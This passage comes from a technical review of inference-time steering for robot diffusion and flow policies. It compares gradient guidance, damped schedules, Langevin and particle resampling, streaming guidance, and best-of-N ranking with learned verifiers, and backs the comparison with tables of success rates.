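| Goal changed | 26.0 → 52.1 | 21.1 → 34.2 | 14.6 → 31.8 | 23.5 → 39.5 |
| Appearance changed | 86.5 → 73.2 | 79.0 → 64.2 | 79.2 → 66.9 | 83.4 → 69.5 |
| Instruction reworded | 96.4 → 84.1 | 88.1 → 71.6 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 95.0 → 79.5 |

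The targets were correct in all of these tests, so the harm comes from the push itself. A point above the object only roughly describes a good approach, and pulling a suitable movement towards it can spoil the grasp. *VG-Steer* also reports that guidance can do harm where the base policy is nearly always right. Its search for a suitable strength doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether the score improves, and the score can improve while the grasp gets worse. Liu, Singh and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO results cover only moved objects and changed goals, so they don't show how much their method would harm tasks the policy already does well.

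For π0.5, guidance raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points on average when objects or goals changed, and lowered it by about 13 when only the appearance or wording did. If guidance were always on, it would lower overall success once more than about 64% of the tasks were of the second kind, which the policy already handled. A user therefore has good reason to turn guidance on only when the policy is going wrong. With one of the controls in Gökmen and colleagues' real-robot tests, a person watches the arm and presses a direction key to correct it, and the policy runs without guidance whenever no key is pressed.

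## Why guided samples miss their target, and sampling methods that correct this

Many failures of guidance come from a misleading score or a badly chosen strength. But even with a perfect score and a perfect network, guided samples usually don't follow the tilted distribution, because the standard push is correct only for finished outputs and the sampler has to apply it to noisy ones.

### Adding gradients under noise

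The tilted distribution is a product, p(x) · exp(λ r(x)), so an output is likely only if it is plausible under the policy and has a high score. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that guidance instead approximates a sum, which is large wherever either term is large. In a toy example, they targeted a point outside all of the base distribution's modes. Guided samples drifted outside the modes, whereas samples from the true product would gather in the nearest one. Under a sum, if a user clicks on the table between two bowls, the arm could reach for the empty table.

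Adding gradients cannot produce a sum of distributions, even if the resulting samples resemble one. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, the work that Wang, Wang and colleagues cite for their argument. The gradient of a product's logarithm is the sum of the gradients of its factors' logarithms, so adding them is right for finished outputs. Partway through denoising, however, the sampler needs the gradient for the product with noise added to it. Adding the gradients instead gives the gradient for a product of factors that were each noised separately. The two differ because the order of noising and multiplying matters, as *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024) also states.

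If two Gaussian distributions have the same centre and a variance of 1, their product has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises that to 1.5. The sampler instead uses the product of the noised distributions, which each have a variance of 2, so their product has a variance of 1. Its gradients are therefore 1.5 times as steep as they should be. The error disappears as the noise is removed, but by then the sample is largely settled.

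Smaller denoising steps don't solve this. Du and colleagues trained a model with more steps, so that ordinary sampling used as much compute as their corrected method, but its samples still matched the product distribution much less closely.

### The average over possible endings

The correct push follows from doing the operations in the right order. With noise added to the tilted distribution, the probability of a noisy sample x at time t is its ordinary probability multiplied by

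hₜ(x) = E[ exp(λ r(x₁)) | xₜ = x ]

As before, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1. The average is over every finished output x₁ that the base policy could still produce from x. The exact push is proportional to the gradient of log hₜ(x).

Nobody can compute this average for a large policy, so practical systems estimate it from a few endings, often only one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analyze this shortcut in a case they can solve exactly, where the base distribution is a Gaussian with variance V and the score is minus the squared distance from a goal. For this score, the average push from one random ending equals the push at Tweedie's clean estimate if the gradient runs back through the network to the noisy sample, so their analysis also applies to a common form of the guidance described in the previous section.

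Only the product λV matters. Their formulas for the correct result are

shift towards the goal = 2λV / (1 + 2λV), remaining variance = V / (1 + 2λV)

and for guidance with one ending

shift = √(πλV) · e^(−λV) · erfi(√(λV)), remaining variance = V · e^(−2λV)

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function that grows very fast. The table gives the shift as a share of the distance to the goal, and the variance as a share of V.

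| λV | Correct shift | Guided shift | Correct variance | Guided variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

With a weak tilt, the shortcut causes little error. At λV = 1, however, it pushes the average output past the goal and gives the outputs less than half the correct variance. For example, if the gripper usually ends at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the user wants it at 3, the correct distribution centres on 2, which the base policy occasionally reaches. The guided samples centre on 3.2, beyond the goal and nearly all the demonstrations.

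The cause is that the usual method treats the outcome as settled too early in denoising. In this example, the exact push is smaller than the usual one by a factor of 1 + 2λVₜ, where Vₜ is the variance of the endings still possible at time t. A gentle push is enough while many endings remain possible, because later pushes can still favour the good ones. The usual method considers only a single ending, so it leaves out this variance and pushes too hard at every step where the ending is still uncertain.

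Averaging over more endings removes the error very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k endings can move the final distribution away from the one-ending result by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling the limit for 8 endings would therefore require 8⁴ = 4,096 endings. On their hardware, generating an image with FLUX.1 took 11 to 23 seconds with one ending and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

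The calculation assumes a push whose weight is infinite at the start of denoising, but practical samplers avoid infinite weights. The usual substitutes push too weakly, which offsets part of the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that none of them produces the correct distribution.

### Two bowls and a flat score

Guidance has a different problem when the wanted behaviour lies in another mode. In the two-bowl example, tilting with λ = 4 raises the share of reaches to the right from 10% to 86%, but guidance leaves it at 10% because the score (1 for the right bowl, 0 for the left) has zero gradient around each bowl.

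Sampling more endings doesn't help here. Suppose one of eight sampled endings reaches the bowl on the right. A tiny change to the noisy sample moves each ending slightly but changes none of the eight scores, so the estimated push is still zero. The exact average does change, because the same tiny change makes a reach to the right slightly more or less likely. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that when two modes are equally likely, guidance with any finite number of endings leaves the odds at 50:50, however much better one mode scores.

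A click on the right bowl does provide a slope, and in tests a smooth score moved samples towards the better mode. But the push depends on the slope near the current ending, not on how well the distant mode scores. In another test, the base model sampled from 18 squares of a checkerboard, and the score peaked at one point. Correctly tilted samples had a total variance of 0.46. Guided samples had a variance of 1.93 with one ending and 1.40 with eight, so they were still spread over too many squares.

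A model trained on noisy samples can restore the missing slope. If it predicts the probability P that a noisy chunk will end at the right bowl, then

hₜ(x) = 1 + (e^λ − 1) · P

and this changes wherever P changes. The developer then needs examples of both outcomes and a new model for each new question. Ranking finished candidates, which the next section covers, can also choose between modes because it compares scores instead of following their slope.

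### Damping the early push

The overshoot within a mode has a cheap remedy. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant λ with

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λVₜ), where Vₜ = V(1 − t)² / ( (1 − t)² + t²V )

With λ = 1 and V = 1, the strength starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly, without extra computation. A real policy has no single known V, so the developer has to tune V as well as λ.

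The evidence beyond Gaussians comes from images. With a score for blueness, ordinary guidance on FLUX.1 washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damping turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange. In a quantitative test, a vision-language model scored whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Its average probability of "yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. With 20 images per method, the gain over no guidance is within the margin of error, but damping clearly prevented the drop seen with ordinary guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi did not test damping on robot policies.

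Damping makes guidance strongest at the end of denoising, and Wang, Wang and colleagues found a use for the opposite schedule. Their robot had to pick up a particular block, which the user indicated with a sketched path. Guidance through all 100 denoising steps produced a curved movement like the sketch. When they switched it off for the last 50, the arm went to the right block in a straight line, as in the training data. Early guidance selects the block, and the unguided steps afterwards restore a normal movement. Late guidance suits a user who cares about the exact position within a mode. Before choosing a schedule, a developer therefore has to know whether the score expresses a preference for a mode or for a position within it.

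### Correcting repeatedly at each noise level

Stochastic sampling, the method that Wang, Wang and colleagues recommend, keeps the summed gradients and changes how the sampler uses them. At each noise level k, it works as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current sample, and the system calculates the gradient of the score, ∇r.
2. The system combines them as in ordinary guidance: ε̃ = ε̂ − β · ∇r.
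3. It uses ε̃ to estimate the clean chunk, then adds fresh noise to return to level k.
4. After M − 1 rounds of steps 1 to 3, it takes one ordinary guided step to level k − 1.

The repeated part amounts to the update

x ← x − γ · ( ε̂ − β · ∇r(x) ) + σ · z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, and γ and σ set the sizes of the correction and the noise. This is a form of Langevin dynamics, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Such methods draw from a distribution by making many small random moves that favour its more probable regions.

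At a fixed noise level, the summed gradients correspond to a specific distribution, the noised policy multiplied by the factor for the score. Enough small moves bring the sample close to that distribution, even if it started in the wrong place. This distribution differs from the noised target, but the two coincide when the noise reaches zero, so each earlier level only has to provide a good starting point for the next. For the same reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues can measure the user's distance on the noisy trajectory itself, without Tweedie's estimate.

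Du and colleagues tested the idea on classifier guidance for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With ordinary guidance, a classifier recognised the requested class in 19% of the generated pictures. Langevin updates raised this to 66% with almost no change in picture quality, and a variant that adds momentum to the updates raised it to 90%. The models stayed the same, so Du and colleagues attribute the low initial score to the sampler. *Set It Up* (2025) combines a separate diffusion model for each spatial relation and uses repeated updates of this kind to arrange objects.

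For robots, stochastic sampling widens the range of usable guidance strengths. In the toy kitchen, Wang, Wang and colleagues set β to 5 for ordinary guidance, because larger values produced incoherent movements without improving alignment. With stochastic sampling they set it to 100, and the robot still performed a recognisable skill. A later section compares the success rates.

These methods are slower than ordinary sampling. With M = 4, which Wang, Wang and colleagues use in their maze experiments, the network runs four times at each noise level. Du and colleagues report that their more elaborate samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling. Wang, Wang and colleagues list the slower sampling as a limitation and propose training a new policy to imitate the steered behaviour.

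The method is also only approximate, because its moves have a finite size and four rounds may be too few to reach the intended distribution. The standard correction accepts or rejects each move according to how probable its result is, but a diffusion network outputs gradients, not probabilities. Du and colleagues trained networks that output probabilities up to a constant factor, which doubled memory use and computation. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) derives a similar test from existing networks and comes close to the same improvement. Without such a test, the method still fails when the score r is flat, because ∇r is then zero and the repeated updates only draw further samples from the base policy.

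### Copying the promising candidates

Particle resampling uses the values of the score and needs no gradient. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering. The particles are partly denoised candidates:

1. The system starts k candidates from different noise vectors.
2. It denoises them all for one or more steps.
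3. It estimates the finished output of each candidate and scores the estimate.
4. It converts the scores into weights and draws k candidates in proportion to them, with repeats allowed. Promising candidates get copied, and poor ones tend to disappear.
5. It continues from step 2 with fresh noise for each copy, so the copies drift apart.

The weights can take many forms, as long as their product along each candidate's path is exp(λ r(x₀)), where x₀ is the finished output. One choice is exp(λ · [new estimate − previous estimate]), which favors candidates whose estimated score has improved. When these weights are multiplied, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the final score. Suppose four candidates start with an estimated score of 0, and one rises to 0.5 while the others stay at 0. At λ = 4, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 and the others' weights are 1, so on average it fills 2.8 of the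 four places in the next round.

This works with any program that returns a number, such as a success-or-failure score or a collision checker. It can also choose between the two bowls, as long as at least one candidate is heading for the right one. If each candidate has a 10% chance of that, a group of four will include one only 34% of the time. The results approach the tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows, but small groups approximate it only roughly.

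Resampling can also be combined with gradient guidance. The gradient moves the candidates, and each candidate's weight includes an extra factor, the probability of the step under the base policy divided by its probability under guidance. This factor penalises candidates that improved through steps that are unlikely under the base policy. The method of Liu, Singh and colleagues from the previous section likewise combines a gradient with copying and dropping candidates.

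Feynman–Kac steering with k candidates needs about k times the network computation of a single sample, although the candidates can run in parallel. Scoring the candidates adds to this computation. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which applies the method to protein structures, shows the trade-off between the number of candidates and the number of selection rounds. N scorings shared among M candidates allow N/M rounds, so 64 scorings allow eight rounds with eight candidates but only two with 32.

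Early selection can permanently discard good candidates because the clean estimate used to score them is still vague. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) avoids this estimate by fully denoising every candidate each time it computes a score. In a toy problem, it did so at 51 points during generation, with 100,000 particles for each of the models it combined. Computation on that scale is too slow for controlling a robot.

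The copies also need fresh noise, or they remain identical. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* therefore resamples only at steps where the sampler adds noise. But the usual sampler for flow-matching policies adds none. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow matching with either deterministic or random steps, but two copies of a promising chunk diverge only with random steps.

### Partial sentences as particles

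The problem of summed gradients has a counterpart in models that generate text token by token. *Compositional Generative Modeling* (2024) shows that multiplying two models' next-token probabilities does not give the next-token probabilities of their product, because a token's correct probability depends on everything that could follow it. Sampling exactly from a tilted language model requires multiplying each token's ordinary probability by the average of exp(λ r) over all continuations. This average is hₜ for an unfinished sentence instead of a noisy chunk.

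A system can approximate the rule with particles, which here are several partial replies that it extends and weights, copying the promising ones. Partial replies are hard to score, because an opening such as "I would never" could continue harmlessly or not. Singhal and colleagues describe two earlier solutions. Lew and colleagues (2023) use only scores that they can calculate within a fixed number of tokens ahead, so their method can miss what comes later. Zhao and colleagues (2024) train an additional model to estimate how a partial reply will turn out, which requires new training for each objective.

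Singhal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using diffusion models for text, which hold a rough version of the whole passage at every step that an ordinary reward model can score. π0-FAST, a robot policy that generates tokens, should suit particle methods better than a language model does, because its first tokens already fix the broad direction of the movement.

### Exact guidance for a streaming policy

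A policy that generates a whole chunk can't respond to an obstacle that moves while the robot carries out the chunk. Streaming policies remove this delay by making the sampler's clock the same as the robot's. The sample at time t is the action that the robot performs at time t, and the next action develops from it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the exact push for such a policy:

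push = 2κ(t) · ∇ log u(a, t), where u(a, t) = E[ exp(−J) ]

Here a is the current action, J is the penalty for the rest of the movement (such as for closeness to an obstacle), and the average is over all the ways the base policy might continue. κ(t) is the amount of randomness in the sampler. In a deterministic policy, κ is zero and so is the exact push, because the policy can continue in only one way and there are no alternatives for tilting to reweight. Jiang and colleagues therefore add randomness to an existing deterministic design.

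Two methods estimate u. The first, trajectory ensemble guidance, needs no training. It simulates N short continuations in parallel, calculates log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(−Jᵢ) ] and differentiates the result with respect to the current action. On the T-block task it used 64 continuations of three steps each. The second method trains a critic to learn the value in advance from many simulated futures, including the positions of obstacles.

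The table compares success rates with two chunk-based policies under ordinary guidance and with a simple force that repels the robot from obstacles. None of the policies were trained with obstacles. The last two columns are averages over three simulated arm tasks and three patterns of obstacle movement.

| Method | T-block, fixed obstacles | T-block, obstacle chases the robot | Simulated arm, fixed obstacles | Real arm, moving obstacles |
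|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked diffusion policy | 59% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| Chunked flow policy | 56% | 8% | 57% | not tested |
| Streaming, repelling force | 69% | 30% | 27% | 53% |
| Streaming, simulated continuations | 67% | 36% | 49% | 73% |
| Streaming, trained critic | 74% | 30% | 77% | 77% |

Streaming accounts for much of the gain against moving obstacles, since even the simple repelling force beats both chunked policies when the obstacle chases the robot. The exact formula matters less than its derivation suggests. On the T-block task with fixed obstacles, simulated continuations do no better than the repelling force, and a critic trained on the formula's target reached only 66%. The best critic in simulation learned a measure of collision risk that does not fit the formula's assumptions.

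Simulated continuations still replace the full average with a limited number of endings, so the errors that Dandapanthula and Boffi describe can return. They also extend only a few steps ahead, so they reveal the need for a long detour too late. On the T-block task, they took 18 milliseconds per action, compared with 15 for the critic and 11 for the repelling force. The chunked diffusion policy averaged 92 milliseconds per action and generated eight actions at once, so the robot waited about 0.7 seconds for each chunk.

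Some of the collisions that Jiang and colleagues observed happened because the demonstrations contained no suitable way around an obstacle. In other runs, the push away from an obstacle cancelled the upward movement needed to lift an object. Even exact guidance would not have balanced these two correctly, because the cost included only the obstacles and not the failed lift.

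## Ranking: generating several candidates and keeping one

Ranking leaves the denoising alone and chooses among finished outputs. The procedure, best-of-N sampling, has four steps:

1. The frozen policy generates N candidates for the current observation, each with fresh randomness.
2. A verifier, which can be a trained model or a written rule, scores each candidate.
3. The system keeps the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.
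4. The robot executes that chunk, observes the scene again and repeats the process.

Ranking works with any kind of policy, and the score doesn't need a gradient. In language models, the same procedure picks one reply out of N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does at least as well as reinforcement learning when the score is correct and both methods stay equally close to the base policy.

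### How many candidates it takes

If a share q of the policy's samples show the wanted behaviour, the probability that at least one of N candidates shows it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

In the two-bowl example, the policy reaches for the right bowl 10% of the time. The probability that at least one candidate reaches for it is 57% at N = 8 and 97% at N = 32. If each candidate does so with probability q, a 95% chance of getting at least one requires about 3/q candidates: 29 if q is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

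Suppose reaching for the right bowl scores 1, reaching for the left scores 0, and the system breaks ties at random. With ranking, the robot reaches right in 57% of runs with eight candidates and 97% with 32. Guidance leaves the share at 10% because this score has no slope. Ranking produces exactly the tilted distribution here, with λ = 2.5 for eight candidates and λ = 5.5 for 32, because the choice among candidates that reach for the same bowl remains random.

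Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the tilted distribution's exponent by 100, but best-of-N still keeps the same candidate. Scale affects the choice only when a score sums several terms, such as distance and speed.

### How far ranking moves the policy

The number of candidates limits how far ranking can move the policy from the base distribution. Aminian and colleagues credit Beirami and colleagues (2024) with the bound

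KL(best-of-N ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so ranking multiplies the output's probability by N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs, which equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Ties make it smaller, as the two-bowl example shows.

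| Candidates | Bound on the KL divergence | KL divergence with two bowls | Reaches to the right bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 57% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 97% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.30 | 100% |

Ranking also cannot make any output more than N times as likely as before, whereas guidance has no comparable limit. If a policy produces a broken movement once in 1,000 chunks, a verifier that always gives that movement the top score raises the rate to about 3% at N = 32.

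These limits apply to a single chunk. The divergences of successive choices add up over an episode, so 50 chunks with 32 candidates each could reach a total divergence of 125. A small preference at every chunk can therefore take the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws the winner at random instead of always taking the top score. It keeps candidate i with probability

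exp(λ rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ rⱼ)

At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, so the output is a sample from the base policy. As λ grows, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-N. If λ stays fixed and N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution. The procedure amounts to the particle resampling of the previous section with a single selection at the end.

In the two-bowl example with λ = 4, soft best-of-N reaches to the right in 52% of runs with eight candidates and 80% with 32, compared with 86% for the tilted distribution. With eight candidates, raising λ can increase the share to at most 57%, because no candidate goes right in the other 43% of runs. Soft selection gives candidates with nearly equal scores nearly equal chances of being chosen, which is sensible when small score differences are unreliable. A later section covers its effect when scores are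 faulty.

### A score that the user writes

The simplest verifier is a formula. Yi, He and colleagues (2026), in *SWAP*, used one to steer a humanoid robot that ducks, twists and sidesteps past obstacles. A diffusion policy plans the movement of the body and arms, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. About 20 times a second, the system generates 32 short plans and keeps the one with the highest score. For walking speed, the score is

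r = exp( −‖v − v*‖ / β )

where v is the planned velocity, v* is the wanted one and β is a constant. Because only the order matters, β has no effect on which plan wins.

The user can switch between speed, heading, destination, body height and the position of either arm without retraining. Ranking improved the chosen measure by 34% on average, but it could also change other aspects of the movement. When the score favoured holding both arms in position, the robot began to sidestep, and its score for turning fell below the unsteered level. This can happen because ranking keeps a whole plan, including whatever else the policy tends to combine with the wanted feature.

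To avoid collisions, Yi and colleagues trained a value function on simulated movements, with obstacles added inside or outside the space the robot's body passed through. Ranking candidates with this function raised average success across five simulated tasks from 72% to 88%. On the three tasks with fixed obstacles, the robot touched 2% of the obstacle blocks, down from 13%. The real robot succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, but the study includes no unsteered result on hardware for comparison. In a simulated test with a moving obstacle, the reward rose steeply as the number of candidates increased to 32, then levelled off.

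### What the candidates and the verifier must provide

Ranking helps only if the candidates differ in quality and the verifier scores the better ones higher. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra candidates without a verifier by choosing one of 16 at random in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The success rate rose from 32.2% to 33.0% with π0 and from 43.1% to 44.1% with π0.5. A randomly chosen candidate has the same distribution as a single sample from the base policy, so these differences are due to chance, and any real gain has to come from the verifier.

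A verifier can predict success well and still be useless for ranking. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) first trained a verifier on noised actions, as ordinary classifier guidance requires. It learned to ignore the action and predict success from the scene alone. If an object is already on the floor, failure is likely whatever the robot does next. But all candidates share the same scene, so such a verifier gives them all the same score. The researchers switched to clean actions, so their guidance experiments had to use Tweedie's estimate of the finished chunk.

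Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *RoVer*, where their verifier's scores became nearly constant during training. They suspected that the strong signal from the frozen image and language features was drowning out small differences between actions, and they solved the problem by adding a small network that amplifies the action signal. Before using a verifier, a developer should therefore check how much its scores vary between candidates for the same observation, as well as how accurately it predicts success across situations.

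### Learning from the policy's own attempts

Developers usually run a policy many times to measure its success rate and make little further use of the recordings. Attarian and colleagues turn these runs into training data for a verifier, in a method they call UF-OPS:

1. The policy attempts the task repeatedly, and a person or simulator marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Every chunk in an attempt receives that attempt's mark.
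3. A small network learns to score a chunk from the observation, the chunk itself and the time since the attempt began.
4. At run time, the network ranks the policy's candidates.

The network can be a classifier that predicts success, or it can estimate the time to success. In the second case, the target is γ^(T−t) for a chunk at step t of an attempt that succeeds at step T, and zero for every chunk in a failed attempt. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.61 when success is 50 steps away and 0.13 when it is 200 steps away, so this score favours quick success.

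In a toy test of ranking, a point has to cross a wall through a wide gap or a narrow one, and the demonstrations use each gap half the time. With small disturbances added, the policy succeeded in 59% of 1,000 runs and failed mostly at the narrow gap. Choosing the best of 30 candidates raised success to 90%, largely by sending the point through the wide gap. Ranking works well here because both routes are common and easy to tell apart.

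On a real two-armed robot, the method improved all five tasks:

- placing a block on a piece of cardboard
- putting a ball in a bowl
- passing a hammer from one hand to the other and dropping it in a box
- fitting a cap onto a pen
- stacking two cups

For each task, the researchers trained the policy on 100 demonstrations and the verifier on 60 attempts. With ten candidates per chunk, success rose by 25 to 80 percentage points, with an average improvement of 49%. Each result comes from 20 trials, so the smallest gain is only five more successes and could be luck, but luck could not explain gains on all five tasks. The researchers limited the range of the objects' starting positions because the small policies might never have succeeded otherwise. They did not test the verifiers on new tasks.

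The simulated experiments used far more data, between 3,000 and about 12,000 attempts per task. Sixty attempts may have been enough on the real robot because the starting positions varied so little.

### Ranking compared with guidance

Attarian and colleagues used only ranking on the real robot, but in simulation they used the same verifiers for both ranking and guidance. The table gives success rates in percent. The first four rows cover small diffusion policies that used either exact object positions or camera images. The last row gives the average for π0.5 on 11 LIBERO tasks excluded from its fine-tuning.

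| Task | Unsteered | Ranking, classifier | Ranking, time to success | Guidance, classifier | Guidance, time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-arm handover, exact positions | 56.6 | 62.7 | 59.6 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Fitting a part on a peg, exact positions | 78.2 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 81.7 |
| Two-arm handover, images | 58.1 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Fitting a part on a peg, images | 70.1 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
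| LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 25.5 | not tested | 56.3 | not tested | 75.3 |

Ranking with the classifier was clearly better than guidance for the policies that used images, even though the guidance results for the small policies used the best strength found for each task, while ranking always used ten candidates. With π0.5, guidance did better on 10 of the 11 tasks. Its lead was largest on moving the black bowl at the back onto a plate, where the success rate was 10% without steering, 25% with ranking and 78% with guidance. Guidance probably did better because π0.5 produces similar movements from most noise vectors, so ten candidates offer a limited choice, while guidance can move a chunk beyond all of them.

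Ranking did much less harm than guidance when the verifier did not match the policy. Attarian and colleagues trained two sets of policies, one on demonstrations by skilled operators and one on demonstrations of mixed quality, and then steered each set with the other's verifiers. Ranking changed success rates by between −2 and +3 percentage points. Guidance changed them by between −53 and +4 points, with success falling from 81% to 28% in the worst case. A mismatched verifier can make guidance produce a movement that the policy would never make, but ranking always executes one that the base policy proposed.

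The same experiment shows that a verifier has to learn from the policy it will steer, because policies make different mistakes. Ranking isn't always the best use of a policy's attempts. On the LIBERO tasks, Attarian and colleagues found that DSRL, which learns to choose the initial noise, could match and outperform their method with fewer attempts. But DSRL needs new attempts throughout its training, while the verifier learns from a fixed set.

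### One value function for every policy

A single general verifier would make it unnecessary to collect attempts for each policy. V-GPS (Nakamoto et al., 2024) trains a value function to estimate future reward and uses it to rank the candidates of any policy. It trains this function by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a large collection of stored robot recordings and requires no new attempts.

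Success rates were lower with V-GPS in tests by two groups with competing methods. On the 11 LIBERO tasks in the table, Attarian and colleagues found that it lowered π0.5's success rate from 25.5% to 17.2%. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) tested it with the VLA OpenVLA on a real robot arm, and the success rate was 30% with V-GPS and 35% without. Both groups used the value function that Nakamoto and colleagues had released. Attarian and colleagues suspect that its training data did not include the LIBERO tasks, so the failures may be due more to unfamiliar scenes than to a flaw in ranking by value.

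### Comparing candidates with demonstrated actions

Kwok and colleagues train their verifier on existing demonstrations, with no new attempts or human judgements. OpenVLA generates several actions for each recorded situation, and the system compares them in pairs, treating the action closer to the demonstrator's as the better one. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model learns from 20 million such comparisons to give the better action a higher score, using the preference formula from the section on training. In unfamiliar scenes, learning from comparisons gave 6% less error than learning to predict each action's distance from the demonstrator's.

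Generating every candidate with the VLA would be slow, so the system samples only a few actions from it. On the real robot it sampled five, took a majority vote on whether to open or close the gripper, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the movements and drew 16 candidates from that distribution. This can cause problems when some of the five actions go left and the others right, because the Gaussian is then centred between them and many candidates will go to neither side.

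Kwok and colleagues also measured how much ranking could achieve with a perfect verifier. For each of 1,000 recorded situations, they generated up to 10,000 actions and picked the one closest to the demonstrator's. The error fell roughly as a power law in the number of actions, ending 59.3% below OpenVLA's usual error. That works out to about 6 or 7% less error each time the number of actions doubled.

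The perfect verifier has access to the correct answer, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. Using it to choose among 100 random actions was enough to beat OpenVLA, which shows how little the test depends on the policy. The trained verifier reduced the error by 21% with 64 candidates. V-GPS reduced it by 6% and got worse beyond eight candidates, because more candidates gave it more chances to pick an action it overrated. The test also doesn't require a robot to complete a task. It measures distance from one recorded action, so an equally good movement around the other side of an obstacle counts as an error.

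Ranking improved actual task success, though by less than the scaling curve might suggest. On four unfamiliar tasks with ten real-world trials each, OpenVLA succeeded in 35% of trials without ranking and 60% with it. On ten long simulated tasks, ranking raised success from 49.8% to 56.5%, with gains of at most two percentage points on half of them.

### A verifier that also suggests improvements

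If a verifier can tell in which direction a better candidate lies, only choosing among existing candidates wastes that information. Dai and colleagues trained a verifier that outputs both a score and a direction. Training adds noise to a demonstrated action to create an "anchor", then generates one action on the same side of the anchor as the demonstrated action and one on the opposite side. The network learns to give higher scores to actions closer to the demonstrated one, and to output the direction from each action towards it.

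At run time, the policy proposes N actions, the system adds M variations in the suggested directions, and the verifier ranks all of them. With two of the three policies tested, these variations did better than the same number of random ones. The method still doesn't need access to the denoising steps. But its candidates are no longer plain samples from the policy, so the limit on how far ranking can move the policy doesn't apply.

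In CALVIN, the robot receives five instructions in a row. With the best search settings for each policy, the share of runs in which it completed all five rose from 43% to 49% with the first policy, from 50% to 59% with the second and from 64% to 67% with the third. On a real robot, Dai and colleagues ran ten trials in each of seven conditions, and success rose from 73% to 89%. Most of the gain came from trials with objects in new positions, since the policy already did well with objects in familiar ones.

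This verifier and the one from Kwok and colleagues both reward closeness to a demonstration. They can make a movement more precise or help match it to the instruction, but they can't represent a preference that the demonstrations don't contain, such as wanting a cup carried higher than usual.

### The policy's own confidence

Ranking doesn't need a verifier if the policy's own probabilities indicate which candidate is best. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that choosing the candidate with the highest probability helps in some cases, but that a fine-tuned policy often concentrates its probability so heavily that the candidates are nearly identical.

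Their method, MG-Select, compares the policy's predictions with and without part of its input. For each token zᵢ of a candidate, it calculates

Cᵢ = KL( p(zᵢ | masked input, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(zᵢ | full input, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) )

The masked input omits the instruction, the robot's joint positions, or both. A high value means the missing information strongly affects the prediction, which Jang and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence. The method keeps the candidate with the highest total. With π0-FAST, summing only the first five tokens worked best, probably because those tokens encode the broad direction of the movement.

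A policy trained only on complete inputs handles incomplete ones badly, so Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned it with some inputs removed at random. On eight simulated pick-and-place tasks with 100 demonstrations each, this training produced most of the improvement, raising success from 17.0% to 28.5%, and adding ranking raised it to 31.0%. Over all 24 tasks, ranking contributed more. Success rose from 40.2% to 42.7% with the training and to 48.1% with ranking as well. In a real-robot test with unfamiliar objects and no extra training, the robot succeeded in 23 of 32 trials with ranking and 17 without.

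Confidence doesn't depend on whether the movement works, so this method cannot correct a policy that is confidently wrong. In Park and colleagues' RoboCasa tests, a version of MG-Select adapted to flow matching raised π0.5's success rate from 43.1% to 51.3% but lowered π0's from 32.2% to 28.6%.

### Training on the moments that matter

A verifier that learns from whole attempts treats every moment as equally informative. During most of a task, however, the candidates are almost the same, for example while the arm moves through empty space. The choice matters mainly at a few moments, such as just before a grasp. DiVeR, the method that Park and colleagues propose, gives these moments more weight when it trains the verifier:

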